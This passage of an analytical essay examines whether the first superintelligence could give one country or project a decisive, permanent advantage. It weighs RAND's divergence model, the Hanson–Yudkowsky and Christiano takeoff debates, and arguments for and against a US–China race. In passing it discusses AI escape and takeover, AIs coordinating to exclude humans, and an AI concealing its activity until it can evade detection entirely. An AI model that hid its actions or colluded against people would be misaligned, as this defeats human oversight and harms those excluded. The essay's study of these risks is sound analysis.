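d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

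In the first equation, "min" takes the smaller of the two gaps, because a country learns only from AI that it runs. The "max" term in the second equation is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and then it holds deployment back.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
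| λx | How fast a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
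| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

With λx at −0.14 and nothing else going on, a technology gap halves in about five years, as followers copy and catch up.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, depending on whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether ordinary capital adjusts quickly or slowly. When hardware is plentiful, how quickly capital adjusts affects how soon the income gap appears but not whether it widens. At either speed, the gaps close only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. Then λx·λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, β·ρ is 0.81, so the gaps widen. Deployment improves the technology and the technology increases deployment, faster than rivals can copy either. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

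Scarce hardware breaks that loop, because the leader can't deploy more AI than it can run. But another loop becomes possible: higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment and learning, which raises income again. With fast capital and technology gaps that would otherwise shrink, this loop widens the gaps if β·μ exceeds λx(λh + μ). With β = 0.9 again and λx and λh both at −0.2, a μ of 0.1 makes the left side 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the leader pulls away. If μ is only 0.01, the two sides are 0.009 and 0.038, and the follower catches up. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader's position even as it slows the leader down, provided the leader spends enough of its income on hardware. With slow capital the same loop operates with a delay, and the condition is more complicated.

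RAND warns against treating DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that appeared to match American ones in January 2025, as proof that the follower will catch up, because efficient methods can close a gap in models without closing the gaps in deployment and hardware.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing each parameter independently and at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. A run counted as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades. At that ratio, a leader that spends a tenth of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income.

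The gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, or about half. The share ranged from 38.8 per cent with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62.0 per cent with a 24-month head start and fast capital. The two sides converged in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start was. In the rest, they diverged so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. A longer head start mainly made divergence more extreme and had little effect on whether it happened.

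These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities for the real world. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, and a positive λx always makes the gaps widen, whatever values the other parameters take within their ranges. The choice of range therefore guaranteed that more than half of the runs would diverge. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that AI research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others copy it. The last two figures are guesses, as the report more or less says, and no historical case shows a technology gap reinforcing itself at this rate.

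The technology gap was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs. Sytsma labels these runs "intelligence explosion", but the label covers any positive λx, even one that would take decades to double the gap, so it is a much weaker condition than a takeoff of weeks. Another 80 extreme runs came from reinvestment in hardware and only 2 from the development flywheel, which usually runs into a hardware shortage as it grows. The self-reinforcing runs took a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap, with some taking as little as three, while the others took about 14.5 years. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead can become decisive without a sudden jump, but it gives much less support to the claim that this is likely without AI speeding up AI research.

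Sytsma then reran the extreme cases with a follower that responds once the leader is five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and growth in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, purchasing rules and similar measures. The table gives the share of cases in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

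| Follower's policy | Technology gap feeds itself | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the technology gap was self-reinforcing, even strong denial that failed to prevent a 100-fold gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial that began earlier prevented the gap in about a quarter of these cases. RAND concludes that timing matters more than strength. That fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the others, where strong denial worked about three times as often as weak denial when both began at a fivefold gap, and was only slightly less effective if it started somewhat later. The figures for those other cases also come from only about eighty runs. The model simply changes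 the parameters when the follower acts, without representing how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would cut off the leader's supply chains.

### A capacity for dominance

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never limits growth. Sytsma also works out a version in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. In that version, extra AI adds less while people still do much of the work, which weakens the feedback, but a decisive advantage remains possible. The model also assumes that the AI is aligned and stays under control, so its curves do not describe a leader that loses control of its systems halfway through.

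The equations also leave out alliances and third countries, and they hold the strength of catching up constant however wide the gap becomes, although a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got stronger as the gap grew, fewer gaps would widen without limit, and some would instead level off at a very large size. The report's preface describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but its conclusion says that an advantage can in principle still be contested. The conclusion fits the model better.

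A decisive economic advantage is a capacity for dominance, but the model doesn't show that the leader intends to dominate anyone or could force others to obey. Davidson likewise set military resistance aside. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either nuclear power.

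## The view that many AI systems would keep each other in check

A leader loses its lead if rivals catch up with it or combine against it, and some writers expect rivals to do both. They describe a future in which many capable AI systems exist at once and none can overrule the rest, much as no firm or state can overrule all the others today.

### Hanson on why innovation spreads

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have almost unprecedented effects. Hanson estimated from earlier jumps in growth, such as those brought by farming and industry, that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. But he doubted that one AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky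 put it above 10 per cent. They disagreed mainly about who would get the growth, since an economy that doubles every month can still contain thousands of firms.

According to Hanson, the best competitor tends to get far ahead when early wins make later ones easier, when the first to arrive can seize and defend something valuable with little effort, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead tends to be small when firms need one another's products, when information leaks, and when common standards help rivals use what leaks. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He also thought futurists underrate trade, since small groups can do more alone than they once could but much more if they trade.

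Hanson suspected that the dispute depended on whether AI improves mainly through "architecture", meaning a system's few most basic design features, or "content", meaning its many small, separable parts. If content matters most and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. For one project to win alone, it would need many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times. Hanson considered that nowhere near enough, because he reasoned that an AI able to take over a world of nearly ten billion people would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one of them. That seems too demanding, because the ten billion would not all fight on the same side. Kokotajlo also points out that small, technologically advanced nations have regularly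 beaten huge empires.

Hanson (2023) argued more briefly, in *What are reasonable AI fears*, that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would provide both. If each had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand, but if the first two always came as a pair, it would be one time in a hundred.

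Hanson also expects a dominant AI to have trouble managing itself. The LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, which is critical of him, interprets this as coordination problems like those of large firms. If Hoffman is right that agents with the same goals would act almost as one, copies of a single AI might avoid many of these problems.

Later developments support one part of Hanson's case and count against another. He insisted that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content", while Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a person. Hanson was right about the need for content, since today's language models learn from enormous collections of human writing. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project that entered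 common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Developers have succeeded with something much closer to the method he dismissed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, which by late 2026 looks far too long, though his argument about how progress spreads doesn't depend on that date.

### Christiano on the system that comes just before

Paul Christiano made a different argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated at length. He argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which should already bring nearly as much growth and military capability. So by the time superintelligence arrives, its developer's rivals will have powerful AI of their own, and governments will have noticed.

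Under Christiano's test for what he calls a slow takeoff, world output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19 per cent a year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense might last only a few years.

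Yudkowsky mainly objected that a system with 95 per cent of the technology may have far less than 10 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they are nowhere near able to travel to the Moon. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small improvement could suddenly change its behaviour.

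Christiano had anticipated the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful and should therefore find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce many abilities at once. Christiano's argument seems to fit commercial abilities well, because companies sell each improvement as it comes. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger for abilities that matter only past a threshold, such as escaping detection or disabling an enemy's means of retaliation.

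Gradual progress would give rivals and governments more warning and better tools to respond, but it would not by itself produce a multipolar outcome, as Kokotajlo's argument about hoarded discoveries shows.

### AI as services and as normal technology

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictured it as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services would do AI research, so the collection could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself. People could have superhuman help with almost anything without any system having long-term plans of its own.

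Developers have since moved partly toward the single agent Drexler thought unnecessary, by selling general models that can plan and carry out long tasks in many fields. But customers run many separate copies of these models, often with one checking another's work. Even if all AI took the form of services, one owner could own them all, so Drexler's argument is more relevant to whether an AI would seize power than to whether its owners could.

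Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow adoption to limit anyone's advantage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it and are careful with it where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, since people can limit what even a very capable system can access. Amadori and colleagues describe a wider group of such views, the replacement doctrine. Its adherents think AI may take over much human work but will not give one actor the military technology to prevail over all others.

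Coding agents took only a few years to start doing much of the engineering at AI companies, which is faster than a forecast of decades would suggest. Programmers face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than hospitals or armies do, so adoption elsewhere may still be slow. But AI research is the field that matters most for a takeoff, and it consists largely of programming.

Slow adoption is also a problem for Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. If institutions hold back every useful product like this, AI could become extremely capable in a laboratory while the wider economy changes little. The leader's rivals would then be less prepared than Christiano expects. People who hope for a multipolar world can't easily rely on both slow adoption and a world that AI has already transformed.

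### Returns, training cycles and coalitions

A project trying to become a singleton has to pull away from its rivals, and whether it can depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In Bostrom's and Davidson's steepest equations, growth accelerates and the leader's proportional lead widens. With diminishing returns, the percentage growth rate falls and that lead shrinks. Suppose capability I grows in proportion to its own square root, so that dI/dt = √I. The solution is √I = √I₀ + t/2, where I₀ is the starting level. After 16 units of time, a leader that starts at 4 reaches (2 + 8)² = 100 and a follower that starts at 1 reaches (1 + 8)² = 81, so the leader goes from being four times as capable as the follower to being 23 per cent more capable.

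Nobody knows which curve AI research will follow. Training gives some evidence of diminishing returns, because cutting a language model's prediction error by the same proportion again takes many times as much computing power. But even a small cut can bring a valuable new ability. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), argues that believers in an intelligence explosion haven't shown that growth would keep accelerating for long enough. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and one slow stage can hold up all the others. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would become only ten times faster.

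More researchers can make up for harder problems, at least for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports fast growth in AI research effort, which suggests that the supply of researchers could be very large. But more researchers would not shorten an experiment that has to run for three months. Now that AI does so much of the engineering, the dispute is more about how much it can speed up AI research than whether it can.

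Each round of improvement also takes time. A developer that is six months ahead and needs three months to train a model can finish only two generations before its rival catches up to where the leader started. More chips, power stations and data centres take months or years to build. The leader might go faster by improving the software around the model, or by having the model learn as it works, since neither requires a new training run.

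If the lead is short, the leader must use its better AI to gain control before its rival catches up. Gaining political office or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long, but breaking into the rival's computers and secretly sabotaging its models might take only days. A short lead would therefore matter much more if computer security favored attackers than if it favored defenders.

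Finally, rivals too weak to resist the leader one by one can join forces. If the leader has a strength of 4 and each of five rivals has 1.5, any rival would lose alone, but together they have 7.5. Kokotajlo doubts that coalitions would work as well for AI research as they do for trade, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition is itself another project, which might gain a decisive strategic advantage of its own. His first point applies mainly to coalitions that share research. Countries could also deny the leader chips or threaten it jointly, which wouldn't require their scientists to meet.

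### Whether copying keeps pace

Rivals can restrain the leader only if they stay fairly close to it. Suppose a follower reproduces every advance after a delay d, and the leader's capability doubles every T. The leader is then 2^(d/T) times as capable as the follower. With a delay of six months and a doubling time of a year, the leader is 41 per cent more capable. If the doubling time falls to a month while the delay stays at six months, it is 64 times as capable. If the delay shrinks in proportion, to about two weeks, the leader is still only 41 per cent more capable.

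Kokotajlo came to recognise that the delay between the leader and its rivals shrinks when most of the leader's new ideas come from public research, because the rivals speed up too. It may not shrink if the leader's own AI produces most of those ideas. In RAND's model, too, gaps close only when the catch-up effect is stronger than the feedback that widens them.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that participants sharing what they know might not be enough to stop one of them from dominating. If technology advances smoothly, nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. On a steeper path, the leader dominates through compound growth unless the participants share. But if progress includes sudden jumps, whoever makes the next discovery can take over even if everyone has shared everything until then. He thought nanotechnology would probably follow the steeper path and AI would probably advance in sudden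 jumps. Hanson replied that a claim so far outside experience needed a much better argument than he had seen. Since then, the progress of language models has looked more steady than sudden, though this doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

### Who the checks protect

A world with many AI systems gives people more than one chance to get alignment right. If an early system goes wrong, developers can learn from it and build a better one. Other systems may also be able to contain it, provided defence is not much harder than attack. Hanson wanted developers to carry insurance against the harm their AIs might do, as he thought owners of dangerous dogs should. Developers could also exchange shares in one another's projects, so that nobody lost everything if a competitor succeeded first.

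Hanson argued that emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, would have a reason to spare people even after overtaking them. Killing humans would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations themselves. Humans could keep limited property, such as land, and even a tiny fraction of the income of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on.

Yudkowsky accepted that AIs might cooperate well, but he worried that they would exclude humans. Because they could inspect one another's code, he argued, they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". A peace among AIs would then protect only the AIs. The colonial era offers a precedent. According to Kokotajlo, any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. The balance of power prevented that, but it did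 not protect India or most of Africa from colonial rule.

Competition could also weaken an AI's concern for people. Suppose two systems start with equal resources. If one doubles its resources every year while the other spends some on people and grows by 90 per cent a year, the first will be nearly three times as large after 20 years. A law requiring every system to support people would remove this disadvantage, but somebody would have to enforce it against the strongest systems.

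### How many powers could become one

That enforcer might become a singleton through the kind of binding agreement among AI powers that Bostrom described. The powers might divide resources according to their strength, and people would get good terms only if they still had bargaining power or if some of the AIs represented their interests.

One member could also defeat the rest. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, argued that a state with a lead in obedient digital workers could disarm the world's dictatorships and solve collective-action problems. He thought that if owners could control such workers well enough to keep their own wealth, a state could probably also use the workers to create a singleton.

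A balance of power lasts only if every attempt to overturn it fails, because one success may be enough to create a singleton. If one power had a 5 per cent chance of overcoming the others in each decade, the chance of this happening within 200 years would be about 64 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the long-run risk would be lower if the balance grew more stable with time. But a world that was multipolar in the first years after superintelligence could still end up with a single ruler much later.

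## The case for racing to be first

If one power may end up above all the others, it matters a great deal which one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its democratic allies must reach superintelligence well before China, then use their lead to set rules for everyone else. In his version, the global coordinator is an alliance of states that gets its power to coordinate from superintelligence.

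The argument has four premises. Superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. China will build it if the United States doesn't. A world under China's rulers would be much worse than one under American leadership. And a country with a comfortable lead can do far more safety work than one in a close race with a rival.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War, and he thinks it would be enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks nothing could make up for lacking superintelligence, whereas a country that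 falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate with other strengths.

In 2024 he rated Chinese models as no better than those of America's second-tier labs. He expected China to catch up by building more and by stealing. Its factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, with perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of current Nvidia chips. He thought China could afford the extra cost, because making the processor accounts for less than 5 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would add at most 6 per cent to the cost of a data centre, although slower chips also mean buying more of them and using more electricity. China is well placed to supply the electricity, because in ten years it has added about as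 much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Better methods should give American labs an advantage equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But Aschenbrenner considered the labs' security so poor that China could steal those methods or copy a finished model. He thought someone could pass on the essentials of a training recipe in an hour's phone call. His case for racing therefore depends as much on secrecy as on speed, because leaked advances would speed up China's work too.

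This is decent evidence that China *could* compete, but Aschenbrenner says much less about whether it would try. He writes of "if and when" China's leaders recognize the importance of AGI, and allows that they might stifle its development with regulation instead. He still wants the United States to assume that China will make an all-out effort, because the same leaps in capability that alert Washington should also alert Beijing. Waiting for proof would be risky if a country that starts late can take the lead by stealing the technology.

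Aschenbrenner fears Chinese rule mainly because it would be permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient machines and use near-perfect lie detection to find disloyal citizens. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone. He prefers democracies partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and so trusts societies that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. This reason is attractive, but it fits awkwardly with his goal, because an alliance with complete dominance would have no competitors left to correct it. He hopes that the alliance would follow America's founders and let different values flourish.

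### How a margin could buy safety

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be dangerous whoever goes through it first. Developers might need to pause for six months partway through to check that their systems were safe, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it more controllable. He argues that a leader with a two-year margin could use part of it for this safety work, but that a leader with only a two-month margin would continue at full speed for fear of China.

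A simple model shows how much safety work a lead might allow. Suppose the leader needs T more months at full speed, its rival needs T + L months, and progress is proportional to the computing power used for it. If the leader gives a share s of its computing power to safety, it needs T/(1 − s) months, so it still finishes no later than its rival if s is at most L/(T + L). If T is 24 months, a 24-month lead lets the leader use half its computing power for safety, while a two-month lead lets it use about 8 per cent.

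However, a leader that uses its whole lead for safety work finishes at the same time as its rival. If it needs to finish a year ahead to dominate, the share it can devote to safety in the first case falls from a half to a third. Aschenbrenner's two uses for a lead therefore conflict, and they do so least if a lead of a few months is enough for dominance. But that is most likely in a very fast intelligence explosion, when there is also the least time to notice that something has gone wrong.

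It also matters when the leader uses its lead to slow down. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far better subjects, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This suggests saving a lead until late, but by then the general speed-up that made Kokotajlo revise his argument might have shrunk a two-year lead to about ten weeks. If AI also speeds up safety research, more of it would get done in those ten weeks than in ten weeks now, but people would still have only ten weeks to deliberate and reach a decision.

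### A regime that only America could lead

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty instead of a race "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Each government would be tempted to cheat and would expect the others to do the same. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, when the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals because both would still have thousands of weapons. Secretly building fifty more would have gained either side very little, but if both had disarmed completely, those fifty would have given it a decisive advantage. He thinks an agreement to hold back AI would be as fragile as complete disarmament.

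He proposes instead that the United States win first and negotiate afterwards. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. They would agree because they would know they could not win, and the offer might also dissuade them from a last-ditch attack on American AI projects. Such an alliance would enforce agreed rules, but only after gaining enough power to impose them. If nobody could threaten its supremacy, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense even if it kept its promise and rarely intervened.

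Aschenbrenner says the United States did the same with nuclear weapons, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime that American military power ultimately upheld. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work". But while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, its main proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads of its own. The two rivals created it because both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. American power then helped to hold the regime together, partly by protecting allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

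### Who has taken up the argument

American executives and politicians were talking about an AI race with China well before 2024. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that they often left it unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry and let China or somebody else get ahead. Mateusz thinks two essays from 2024 did most to spread the idea of a race for world domination: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

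The stronger version reached Congress in November of that year, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, but doesn't have to follow its advice. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this was the first of 32 recommendations, and the Commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition is close to superintelligence. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the Commission for giving no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Without such evidence, the recommendation depends on the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's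 case.

President Trump has made a much shorter version of the case. Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) covers a July 2026 interview in which he said that whoever was number one would win, and that he wanted some guardrails but "as little as possible". In September he repeated that "whoever wins AI wins" and, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), argued that winning would itself help to address the risks. This resembles the claim that a lead makes AI safer, but he gave no details of what the winner would do with the lead. On 22 September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", as Innocent (2026) reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. He was using "Superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was not necessarily predicting that the first system to surpass humanity would rule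 it.

Trump rejected international supervision of AI in the same speech, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). His position doesn't necessarily rule out a regime run from Washington, but Aschenbrenner's plan requires the winner to want one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter".

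### Amodei's lead to spend

Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger but draws a different conclusion. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his prediction that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he writes, they could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

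Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for a slowdown. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and Amodei worries that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He thinks companies in democracies can slow down, but by no more than their lead over the Chinese projects. Aschenbrenner wanted to build a lead that could be used to slow down in an emergency, and Amodei in effect believes that the time to use it has come. Trump treats the lead as something to keep. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

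Amodei's rule would give China no chance to pull ahead if everyone could measure the lead. But if American companies slowed down by nine months because they believed they were nine months ahead, and they were really only five months ahead, China would finish four months before them. A cautious government would use only the part of the lead it was sure of, which might be very little.

### Which premises are about fact

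Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States could achieve this soon enough to justify the investment, that it would be good for the United States to get there first, and that racing is its best option even after rivals respond. The first two are factual claims, though nobody can test them yet. The third is mainly a value judgement, but it also relies on predictions about how American and Chinese leaders would use such power. The fourth depends on both factual claims and value judgements.

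Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing would cut the chance of permanent rule by a rival from 40 to 15 per cent but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 per cent. Racing is then the better choice unless losing control would be more than two and a half times as bad as the rival's rule. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about racing if one thinks a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction and the other thinks people could at least go on living under it.

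Aschenbrenner would reject the trade-off because he thinks a comfortable lead reduces both dangers. His argument therefore relies on this factual claim more than it first appears to, and the claim supports racing only if racing produces a comfortable lead. If China responds by racing just as hard, the United States could end up in the neck-and-neck contest that he considers most dangerous.

### What it means to lead

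Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never specifies what "leading" means, including in which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Better drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, which a high benchmark score doesn't provide. Bauschard thinks a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if China could attack American infrastructure with cyberweapons that American systems couldn't detect or counter.

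The best reply is that AI research itself is the capability that matters most. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect a small lead there to become insurmountable. According to Amadori and colleagues, they also expect AI to ease shortages of computing power and energy, perhaps by designing better chips and speeding up their production. On this view, the relevant lead is how much sooner one side automates AI research, and leads in weapons or industry would follow from it.

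This answers the question "lead in what?" and gives a reason to think the lead might last. It doesn't establish how large the lead has to be, and Bauschard's point about factories still applies. If software progress levels off after a burst, as Davidson expects, the contest would shift to building robots and power stations, and China is already very good at building things. The reply is strongest if a research lead produces physical power, or a crippling cyberattack, before that happens.

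Bauschard's concession also doesn't justify a race for dominance. To avoid being conquered, a country only needs to stay close enough to its rivals to defend itself. Only the arguments about gaining safety and leading a global regime depend on it being far ahead.

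## The case against racing

Critics of racing often accept that the first superintelligence might bring decisive power. They argue that this makes a race more dangerous for everyone in it, including the country that is ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions but ask what else would be true if both held. They find three dangers that a state would have to survive, one after another, to win the race.

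The first argument against racing is that it could start a war. To be decisive against a nuclear power, an AI must be able to stop that power from retaliating, so a government that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack before the project succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the victim wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to beat them. The United States might hide the project, which would be hard given the construction and electricity involved. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but that means a very close race, with none of the spare time for safety that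 Aschenbrenner wanted. Better security doesn't remove the risk, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' own assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of superpowers could also overwhelm its owner's. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to be decisive against rivals with their own advanced AI, and that would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

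Even if a state kept control of the AI, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. This weakens the argument for racing in order to protect democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give each country enough confidence to hold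 back.

That low threshold depends on how badly the lone racer does. In another of their examples, the United States puts the risk of losing control of its superintelligence at 10 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. The United States chooses to build, even though it believes China will probably hold back. The example leaves out war and a coup at home. If those two dangers are small, a government that trusts its engineers can still have good reason to race.

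### If the advantage is large but not total

Suppose the leader gets much better drones and cyberweapons and a faster-growing economy, but its rival's submarines could still destroy its cities. The rival can survive coming second, so it has far less reason to risk a war. If the AI escapes, other countries have a better chance of containing it. The danger at home shrinks least, because a system too weak to disarm China might still be strong enough to help a faction seize the US government.

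There is also less reason to race if winning would not bring a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the race would then have no clear finish line, and that countries that fell behind might catch up and could not be dominated, at least if they acted together. Katzke and Futerman say that a government can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

This argument is strong against someone who wants the United States to race because they think the winner takes everything, but much weaker against someone who wants ordinary military and economic superiority, which countries have often pursued without destroying themselves. The second person still has to explain why a smaller advantage is worth hurrying for, since an AI may be hard to control however large its owner's lead is.

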